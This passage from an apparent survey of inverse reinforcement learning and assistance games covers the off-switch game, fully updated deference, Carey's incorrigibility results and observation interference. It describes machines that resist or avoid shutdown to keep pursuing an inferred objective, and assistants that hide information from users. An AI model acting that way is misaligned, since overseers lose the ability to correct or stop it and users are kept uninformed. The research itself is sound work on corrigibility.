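Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity about constants and scale, which they consider a matter of representation, from ambiguity that an experimenter can remove by observing the person in further environments of the experimenter's choosing. They assume that the person acts optimally and that rewards depend only on the state. Under these assumptions, an experimenter who fully controls where each action leads can measure the reward of every state in two stages.

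The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter groups the states into pairs. From either state in a pair, a person can stay or move to the other, and their choice shows which they prefer. One environment can contain many pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates.

In the second stage, the person chooses in each remaining state between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Suppose the library is the best state, with a reward of 1, and home is the worst, with a reward of 0. If the person prefers staying at the café to an even gamble, the café is worth at least 0.5 to them. If they then prefer a gamble with α = 0.25 to staying, the café is worth at most 0.75. Each further experiment halves the remaining range, and one environment can test all the states at once. For d states and an error of at most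 ε, the number of environments grows only with log(d/ε).

Amin and Singh acknowledge that this much control is unrealistic, so they also tested an experimenter who could only put up walls in a maze. One of the maze's 100 squares was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their algorithm chose each new maze to eliminate as many as possible of the reward functions that fit the behaviour. The table gives the largest error for any square, averaged over 20 simulations in which the experimenter saw the complete policy.

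| How the experimenter chose mazes | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| At random, by the better of two methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| To eliminate the most reward functions | 16 | 0.97 |
| To eliminate the most reward functions | 25 | 0.27 |

Amin, Jiang and Singh continued this work in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Rolland and colleagues summarise the main result of both papers as recovering the reward function to within a constant by choosing environments interactively. The simulated agents acted optimally in every new maze, which a person is unlikely to do in a maze they have just entered.

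Asking the person questions can provide similar evidence without any building work. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour can identify the reward for every possible transition exactly, if the noise follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β. Comparing whole days wouldn't expose the altered reward function at the fork, but comparing walks that stop at the café door would, because they would include the 5 for entering but not the 5 for leaving. The person would have to judge each piece without thinking about what comes next, which few people naturally do when they think about walking to a café.

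### Predictions that need no further evidence

Some predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust credit this finding to Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and to van der Laan and colleagues. The shaping formula shows one such case. If we add a known amount to the reward for some action and keep the transition probabilities and γ the same, the fitting reward functions still differ only by shaping, so they still imply the same behaviour.

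Suppose the library introduces an entry fee that lowers the person's reward by 2. Under both the true and the altered reward function, the library's net value falls from 1 to −1, and library visits are predicted to fall from 73 to 27 percent. The harm to the person is also the same under both. The soft value of standing at the fork drops from 1.31 to 0.31, and any fitting reward function that gives different levels still gives a loss of 1. However, the observer has to know how much the fee lowers the person's reward, and can't work that out from the price alone.

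The observer can also predict what happens when an option disappears, since shaping still cancels for the options that remain. Predictions are riskier when the change affects where actions lead. Rolland and colleagues prove that predictions carry over to a new environment exactly when watching the person there would not narrow the set of reward functions any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent, and the reward function could not be fully identified because the wind changed independently of the agent's actions. After four environments with different winds, the inferred reward function was still wrong but produced the right policy under a new wind.

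Rolland and colleagues found the same in a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Observing the firm in two environments was enough to predict its behaviour in a third, but not to identify its reward function. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could identify the weights exactly from two environments. That result depends on the sum including everything that affects the firm's reward.

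### Acting on the whole set

When a prediction does depend on which reward function is true, most methods still pick one that fits and proceed as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set. For each possible decision x, the observer works out the largest loss that any fitting reward function would imply, and then chooses the decision for which this loss is smallest:

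choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all fitting r.

L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward function. The resulting worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the evidence is for that decision. If this loss is too high, the observer should collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who cares about three kinds of object on a road. The observer has six pieces of evidence about her preferences and wants to know how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true value is 0.39, but the reward functions that fit the evidence give values from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an observer who picked any fitting reward function could be wrong by up to 1.64. The method's main benefit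 here is to show that the evidence doesn't establish which way Alice would rather steer, since the range includes zero.

The cautious decision can depend heavily on the most extreme candidate reward functions. Suppose a machine has to choose a destination for the person when the day ends at the café, and it considers only the true and the altered reward function. Choosing the library could lose 4 and choosing the café could lose 1, so the machine chooses the café, which is wrong. If it also considers a reward function that subtracts 5 for entering the café and adds 5 for leaving, choosing the café could lose 6, so the machine chooses the library. If the bonus can be any size, the possible loss from either choice has no limit. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming every reward lies between 0 and 1.

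A Bayesian observer would instead weight each candidate reward function by its probability, so that far-fetched ones counted for little. But reward functions that predict the same choices in an environment also assign the same probability to the observed actions. More observation in that environment therefore doesn't change their relative odds from those set by the prior.

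## What a machine does when it acts while still learning

A machine that helps someone has to act before the evidence is as good as an observer could wait for, and its actions affect both the person and the evidence that comes next. Suppose the machine at the fork still assigns equal probability to L and C, and the person makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The person's average reward then depends on whether the person or the machine chooses.

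| Who chooses the destination | Reward under L | Reward under C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine, on its first guess (the café) | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| The person, every day | 0.73 | 1.86 | 1.29 |
| The machine, once it knows what the person likes | 1 | 2 | 1.50 |

A machine that takes the person to the café from the first morning stays in the top row, because it never sees the person choose. It does better if it lets the person choose for a while, and better still if it then takes over once it has learned enough. By these figures, the machine has a reason to leave the decision to the person only until then.

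### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined this situation, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. It is an MDP with two players, a person and a machine. The reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, which describes what the person wants. Both players receive this reward and start from the same prior over θ, but only the person knows its value. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes expected reward. The definition assumes that people know their own θ, so it doesn't fit someone still finding out what they like.

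In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot shares the person's reward but doesn't copy their desires. If it infers that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should bring them coffee, not want coffee itself. The cooperative game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Ordinary IRL leaves this out because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes a cup of coffee efficiently, for example, does little to show a robot where the spare coffee is.

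Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Take a person with θ = 0.52:

1. Acting as if alone, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04.
2. The robot would conclude that θ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75, and make 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to this person.
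3. If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1. The robot concludes that they value the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The person gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2. By the same calculation, making one of each is the better choice for anyone with θ between about 0.446 and 0.554. A robot that assumes people choose only for immediate value would infer that θ is exactly 0.5 for all of them, while a robot that expects teaching would infer only that θ lies in this range.

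The machine can benefit from asking questions or holding back, even without a separate reward for doing so, because what it learns improves its later decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that solving the game amounts to solving a partially observable MDP, in which the decision-maker can't see part of the state (here θ), and that the machine's current belief about θ is all it needs to remember about the past. Such problems still take a great deal of computation to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the work by an exponential factor, using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. In the larger games this made solvable, the person's best policy again included teaching.

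### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the objective removes this reason. In their game, the machine has a plan worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three options:

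- It can act at once and bypass the person, which is worth E[U] on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. A person who judges correctly allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

For any U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so waiting is never worse on average than the other two options. It is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

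Suppose the plan is worth +4 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields an expected 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Waiting for the person's answer yields 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 2.4, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. The difference of 2.0 is the value of information, which is what a decision-maker gains by learning something before choosing. All of it comes from the 40 percent of cases in which the person's answer prevents a loss of 5.

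Waiting helps only if the person's answer depends on whether the plan is good. If the person decided by tossing a coin, waiting would yield half of 0.4 on average, so the machine would do better to disable the switch and act. The earlier conditions for an informative action therefore apply here too, including that the person knows what the plan would do.

### When the person may be wrong

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

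0.6 × 4 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 5 × e = 2.4 − 4.4e.

This exceeds 0.4 while e is below 2.0/4.4, or about 0.45. The machine should defer even to someone who is right only slightly more often than not. In general, if a plan gains g with probability p and otherwise loses l, and acting is better than doing nothing, waiting pays while

e < (1 − p)l / (pg + (1 − p)l).

As p approaches 1, this limit falls to zero.

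| Machine's probability that the plan is worth +4 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate below which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 3.10 | 3.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 | 0.012 |
| 0.999 | 3.991 | 3.996 | 0.0012 |

The machine lets a person who is wrong 5 percent of the time influence its decision when it is 90 percent sure, but not when it is 99 percent sure. The person's judgement is equally good in both cases, but the machine has less to learn from it when it is more certain.

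If the person instead follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, they wrongly stop a plan worth +4 1.8 percent of the time and wrongly allow one worth −5 0.7 percent of the time. The machine then stops deferring once it is more than about 98.6 percent sure that the plan is worth +4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for a machine whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

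σ² × (average rise in the chance of permission per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the person's answers follow the plan's value. The second is what the machine would lose if the person's answers were random. Sometimes the second term should outweigh the first. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a large red off switch.

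A designer who keeps the machine permanently unsure makes it less useful. Suppose the evidence supports 99 percent confidence, the designer has fixed the machine's confidence at 60 percent, and the person errs one time in ten. The machine waits, which yields 3.56 on average, when acting immediately would yield 3.91. In the simulations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the person gained most when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from.

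In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the machine has to learn a person's utility from noisy choices, such as comparisons between risottos with different amounts of butter. Benavoli and his co-authors again find that the machine leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about that utility, but every comparison the person makes reduces the uncertainty.

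### Whether the reason lasts

The off-switch result supports the claim that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to keep people able to act, but not the further claim that this reason lasts. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a website about AI alignment, is the best-known statement of this difficulty. It concerns corrigibility, which means that a machine lets people correct it or shut it down.

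In Arbital's example, a machine gives equal probability to three utility functions and starts to pursue the first. It sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that the right function must be the second or the third. Suppose pursuing the right function yields a utility of 10, pursuing the wrong one yields 0, and people left to themselves would achieve 6. Letting the programmers shut it down is then better than guessing, which yields 5 on average. But the machine can get 10 by avoiding the shutdown, finding out which function is right and then pursuing it.

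The value-of-information argument gives the machine a reason to get information, but allowing a shutdown is only one way to get it. The machine could also question people, read what they have written or watch them. If it expects to learn enough in these ways later, it has a reason to resist a shutdown now.

Deferring to people makes sense for a machine only if they tend to do what the right utility function recommends, and in that case their behaviour is evidence about that function. An approach Arbital considers, making the machine believe that it can't learn the function by observation, fails for this reason. Doubts that no evidence can settle don't help either, because the machine averages over the possibilities and acts as if it had a fixed objective.

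Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes Stuart Russell's replies to this objection, with answers from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a machine with a broad prior converges gradually, and that it acts cautiously and asks permission until it does. If it plans to keep observing, he said, it will propose that too and accept a refusal, unless it is certain that observing is harmless. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior had ruled out the true one. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that differed by 0.1 percent, he argued, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of what they could have had.

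Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops asking when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen while it still has doubts. It can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. Nobody would need to switch off a machine whose rule learned human values perfectly, but the machine still wouldn't let people do so. If someone made a mistake in writing the rule, the machine wouldn't let them fix it.

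Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of human utility that nothing will correct. If it can't, it stops deferring only when people no longer need it to, and in Arbital's example 10 really is better for them than 6. If it can, it stops deferring just as early, but the 10 measures something nobody wants.

The outcome at the fork depends on the behavioural model. A machine that is certain of L and treats every café visit as a mistake will take the person to the library every day. If the person had unseen reasons for those visits, this leaves them worse off, and more observation of the same kind won't reveal the error. Russell's 0.1 percent offers limited reassurance because it refers to the reward people would lose, and a reward function that predicts their past choices perfectly can still lead to a large loss when circumstances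 change.

Ambiguity can also give the machine reason to defer for longer. Suppose the machine gives equal probability to the true reward function at the fork and to the altered one, which adds a bonus of 5 for entering the café and which ordinary days can't rule out. Once the café lets rooms and visitors stay, taking the person there is worth 2.5 on average, and taking them to the library is worth 1. Letting the person choose is worth 3 on average if they judge correctly. The machine therefore has a new reason to let the person choose, as long as it hasn't ruled out the true reward function.

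### When the machine's hypotheses are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine can be uncertain about the objective and still have no reason to defer to a person if the right hypothesis is missing from those it considers. Suppose a programmer drops the minus sign in the off-switch example, so that the machine considers only +4 and +5 as possible values of the plan. It is unsure which is right and expects 4.4 from acting. The plan looks good in both cases, so no answer from the person could change the machine's decision.

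In Carey's games, the machine has a 10 percent chance of having the wrong reward function. A faulty machine takes a path that it values at 2 or 54, when the true values are 2 and −50. An alternative path is always worth 1. The faulty machine takes a path with a true value of −50 in 5 percent of games, which lowers the average value by 2.5 and makes it negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch makes no difference, because the faulty machine ignores it.

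If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can tell it to take the safe path and shut it down if it disobeys. This yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the machine can avoid the place where the switch works, the faulty version will avoid it. Rewarding the machine for shutting down makes even the correct version shut down. Carey also tries giving it exactly the reward it would have earned by continuing. Whether it then avoids the switch depends on trivial gains and losses, such as whether it can use the switch's parts for something else.

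Carey concludes that an off switch shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors, since it has to work when something else has failed. He recommends a small, separately verified module that can override the machine, along with incentives for the machine to keep that module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It puts deference in separate reward terms that always take priority over the task, so no amount of confidence about the task can outweigh them. The paper proves that maximising a single reward can't meet a standard set of corrigibility requirements in every environment where the machine could shut down or tamper with its own rewards, which is why it keeps the terms separate.

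### When a helpful assistant hides information

People can use their ability to act only if they know what is going on. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) studied games in which neither the person nor the assistant sees everything. They asked whether an assistant that fully shares the person's reward would ever give the person less information than it could, and found that it sometimes would, for any of three reasons.

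The assistant may know something that it can't say directly. Suppose a person wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which ones will work with their other software. The assistant can hide the incompatible versions so that the person picks one that works. It has no such reason to hide them if it can tell the person which versions work, or if it has no private information. In another example, an assistant installs software that fails half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it didn't. The best assistant turns on error messages, which raises the average reward from 0 to 0.5.

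An assistant may also hide the truth to find out what the person wants. Suppose someone has to pick one of two computers for a job. Both are built around ordinary processors and differ only in brand, which the person hardly cares about. They care much more about whether a computer is built around graphics processors, and the assistant will need to know which kind they prefer when it schedules later jobs. If the assistant describes the computers honestly, the person's choice will reveal only which brand they prefer. The assistant can instead make one computer look as if it had graphics processors and learn from the choice whether the person prefers them.

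The two players could avoid this with a code, in which picking the first computer means "I like graphics processors". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible, because the person would have to ignore which computer they prefer. They prove that the incentive disappears if both players can send each other messages. Their proof assumes that messages take no effort and that each player understands the other, but people soon tire of being asked about every decision.

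The third reason arises when the person makes mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The person can learn which setting is better and by how much from a full manual, or only which is better from a short summary. With β = 1, a person with the manual makes many mistakes when the difference is 1 and hardly any when it is 7, so their choices are worth 3.86 on average. A person with only the summary always expects a difference of 4, and their choices are worth 3.93 on average. The assistant therefore provides the summary, although neither player has any private information. This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula, under which a person who knows that one option is better still often picks the other if the difference is small.

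In a simulation by Emmons and colleagues, a person chose among five products, each with one quality that the person could see and another that only the assistant might see. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. With more private information, it did best by hiding more products, though hiding too many wasted what the person knew. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five products and so made the choice itself.

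Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can account for the interference and still form accurate beliefs. But few users will know the policy, and someone who notices that an assistant has hidden something can't easily tell whether it did so for their benefit.

### A building game with 10^400 goals

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger game based on Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are about 10^400 possible plans and more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain one point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose one point for each mistake.

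A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, which helped a little. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

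AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions.

The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant, so they recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. A model close to Boltzmann rationality predicted the recorded actions worst, with an average log loss of 12.2 per action. Models that imitated the recordings had a log loss of about 2 but built more slowly than real people. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted almost as well, matched people's building speed, and produced the best assistants.

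Laidlaw and colleagues tested the finished assistant with this simulated person on new houses. They compared it with a program that predicted the person's next actions and with a version of that program further trained to imitate a human expert assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
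| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. It learned from corrections too. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

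This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while very unsure of the goal. It doesn't address the dispute about deference. The participants had an exact plan in front of them, the training houses came from the same collection as the test houses, and the assistant had no off switch to protect or disable.

### Guarantees for repeated play

AssistanceZero works well in practice but comes with no guarantee. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for a simpler game played over many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that only they can see and takes an action. The assistant responds, and both then see the reward. They have to develop a code as they play, since each action by the person both earns reward and gives the assistant information.

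Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure performance against the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight. The number of pairs grows very quickly. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are already 5^15, or about 30 billion. They give efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward eventually reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best pair's. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

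After T rounds, the total shortfall from the 63 percent level is at most of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the bound improves to √T, and halving the average takes only four times as many rounds. The preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The person also has to follow the prescribed algorithm, and the assistant has to see the reward after every round, which a real assistant usually can't.

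### A robot that expects to be taught

A machine can infer a person's objective from a single action if it expects the person to be teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give the example of a person and a robot building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot does.

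Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts with a probability of only 0.2 for A. The person places a block at the side. A robot using ordinary IRL reasons that someone who wanted A would always do this, while someone who wanted B would do it half the time, so its probability for A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

The robot still assigns B a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes B. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would also have completed B. Whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one third, the person can't get shape A, however rational the robot's model assumes they are.

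In the new method, the robot assumes the person knows how an ordinary IRL robot would react. Someone who wanted B would then start with the block on top, because this reveals exactly what they want without reducing their reward. So if the person starts with a block at the side, the robot concludes that they want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies if every goal has its own signalling actions and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. Many games won't meet these conditions, but their algorithm checks whether a given game does.

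The method works less well if the person isn't trying to signal. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1, so the two players can earn at most 2 with their next two blocks. With the same initial probabilities, the average rewards are as follows.

| Robot | Person builds without signalling | Person signals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Expects signals | 1.2 | 2.0 |

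The robot that expects signals does worse with an ordinary builder, because it misreads someone who wants shape B and happens to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this robot still gives people more control over the outcome. Someone who learns its convention can get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start, while nobody can get shape A from the ordinary robot.

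## When people err in systematic ways

A robot that assumes people are teaching it misinterprets the actions of someone who is just building something. Any wrong assumption about how people choose can mislead an observer, and the most common is that their mistakes are random. The Boltzmann formula treats each mistake as independent of the last and serious mistakes as rare, but people often repeat the same serious mistake.

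### A repeated mistake looks like a taste

Suppose the library at the fork is closed on Mondays and the person keeps forgetting. Hypothesis L is true, so the library is worth 3 to them and the café 1. Because they think the library is open, they set off for it 73 percent of the time. Over ten Mondays, they walk to the locked door seven times and go to the café three times.

The observer knows the opening hours and assumes that the person does too. Someone who wants books and knows the hours should expect −2 from the library walk and 0 from the café, and should take the walk only 12 percent of the time. So the observer considers another explanation, W, in which the person doesn't care about books but enjoys the library path enough to give the walk a net value of 1. Under W, the person would take the walk 73 percent of the time. Even if the observer starts out 99 percent sure of L, three Monday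 walks in a row raise the probability of W to 0.70, and the full ten Mondays raise it to 0.99.

Lowering the rationality coefficient β doesn't solve the problem, because a Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two actions takes the worse one at most half the time. No value of β therefore makes seven walks in ten the expected result under L.

An observer who allows for forgetting has a third explanation, that the person wants books but forgets the library is shut. It fits the ten Mondays exactly as well as W does. A notice at the fork saying that the library is shut would help tell the two apart, because someone who wants books would then take the walk 12 percent of the time, while someone who loves the path would still take it 73 percent of the time. The distinction also matters for helping the person, who needs a reminder if forgetful and no help otherwise.

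Assuming a specific bias can also lead to wrong inferences. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer who instead attributes the delay to a bias toward immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine with that belief could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

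### False beliefs and temptation

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a behavioural model with two kinds of error. The person may have false beliefs, which the model represents as probabilities over possible states of the world. The person may also discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting.

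Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. With k = 1 and time in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as $3.23, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Thirty days later, they will prefer to take the $100 immediately. This can't happen with an ordinary discount factor γ, because the relative weight of two rewards then depends only on the time between them.

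Evans and his co-authors imagined people walking through a small neighbourhood to find lunch. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a meal can be tempting and then regrettable. Suppose a doughnut shop two steps away gives 6 and then −4, and a vegetarian café one step beyond it gives 2 and then 4. If k = 1 and walking takes no effort, the values are as follows.

| Where the person decides | Doughnut shop | Vegetarian café |
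|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6/3 − 4/4 = 1.0 | 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.3 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 6/1 − 4/2 = 4.0 | 2/2 + 4/3 = 2.3 |
| Without discounting | 2 | 6 |

A "naive" person doesn't foresee the change, so they set off for the vegetarian café and end up eating doughnuts. If a detour that avoids the shop takes one extra step, a "sophisticated" person, who foresees the change, takes it, because at the start the café is still worth 2/5 + 4/6 = 1.07 to them, slightly more than the doughnuts they would otherwise eat.

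The observer infers the rewards, the beliefs, the type of person, k and the amount of random error together, starting from uniform priors. When someone heads for the vegetarian café and then turns into the doughnut shop, the model's two main explanations are that the person chooses very erratically, or that they are naive and prefer the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. In another test, the person chose doughnuts in two of three episodes and took the long detour to the vegetarian café in the third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

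Evans and colleagues then showed similar episodes to human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people knew the walker was well informed and had already seen the walker choose the vegetarian café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation. In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, mostly mentioning a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a nearer doughnut shop. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. In the third, 50 people judged the three episodes together, and 54 percent thought the walker preferred the vegetarian café.

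That majority is within the 7-point margin of error of an even split. The walkers were also invented, so the experiments show that the model's inferences about people roughly match those people make about each other, but not whether either set is right about real diners. Evans and his co-authors list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### Biases that make people easier to read

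Someone who makes systematic mistakes is not necessarily harder to learn from. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people with many biases, each produced by changing one part of the Bellman equation.

| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | A Boltzmann average replaces the maximum | Random error |
| Transition probabilities | Likely outcomes seem more or less likely than they are | Misjudging one's control over events |
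| Transition probabilities | Good or bad outcomes get extra weight | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward | Losses and gains count unequally, and large ones count for less than their size | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | The person cares about the peak instead of the total | Ignoring how long an experience lasts |
| Discounting | A low γ, a short planning horizon or hyperbolic weights | Short-sightedness |

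The experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact bias watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs about the reward function by Bayes' rule. The observer was scored by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it ended up giving to the true reward function, so lower is better. After 30 steps, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a perfectly rational person. The observer did best with strong optimism, set so that the person treated an even chance of gaining an extra 1 as a 96 percent chance.

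A biased person's actions can reveal more about their goals than a rational person's, because a rational person often does the same thing whatever they want. In a grid with slippery ice, a rational walker backs away from a hole whichever of two prizes is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which reveals their preference. Chan and his co-authors prove that in some environments a rational person's whole policy reveals nothing about their reward function, while a biased person's policy reveals it completely.

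The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, or 1.39 nats of uncertainty. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so their behaviour carried only 0.004 nats of information about the reward function. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour carried 0.70 nats.

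These gains depend on picking a helpful strength for each bias, and many biases made inference worse at extreme strengths. They also depend on the observer knowing the bias. An observer who treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 could do worse than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior, because the first could become confident in a wrong answer. The observer who watched the ten Mondays, for example, began with a probability of 0.99 on the truth (a log loss of 0.01) and finished with about 0.01 (a log loss of 4.6).

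A roughly correct model of the bias recovered much of what the observer had lost. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who modelled a short planning horizon as a low discount factor, or vice versa. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, though they tested no real people.

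### Learning the errors from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so one alternative is to learn from data how people turn rewards into actions. Shah and colleagues represented this process, the planner, as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. After training the network, they could hold it fixed and search for the reward function that best explained a new policy.

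Without further assumptions, the data provably can't determine both the planner and the reward function. One group of researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations, then tried two ways of supplying the missing information. In the first, they trained the planner on tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in other tasks. In the second, they assumed that people are close to optimal, so they started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

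They tested both on 8,000 policies from 12 kinds of simulated people in 14-by-14-square mazes. Six kinds chose without noise and six with Boltzmann noise. The table gives the reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner learned from a near-optimal start | Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal |
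|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87 | 74 | 87 | 89 | 98 |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86 | 74 | 91 | 88 | 96 |
| Naive hyperbolic, with noise | 53 | 77 | 99 | 76 | 48 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7 | 84 | 79 | 86 | 9 |
| Average of all 12 | 67 | 80 | 90 | 86 | 72 |

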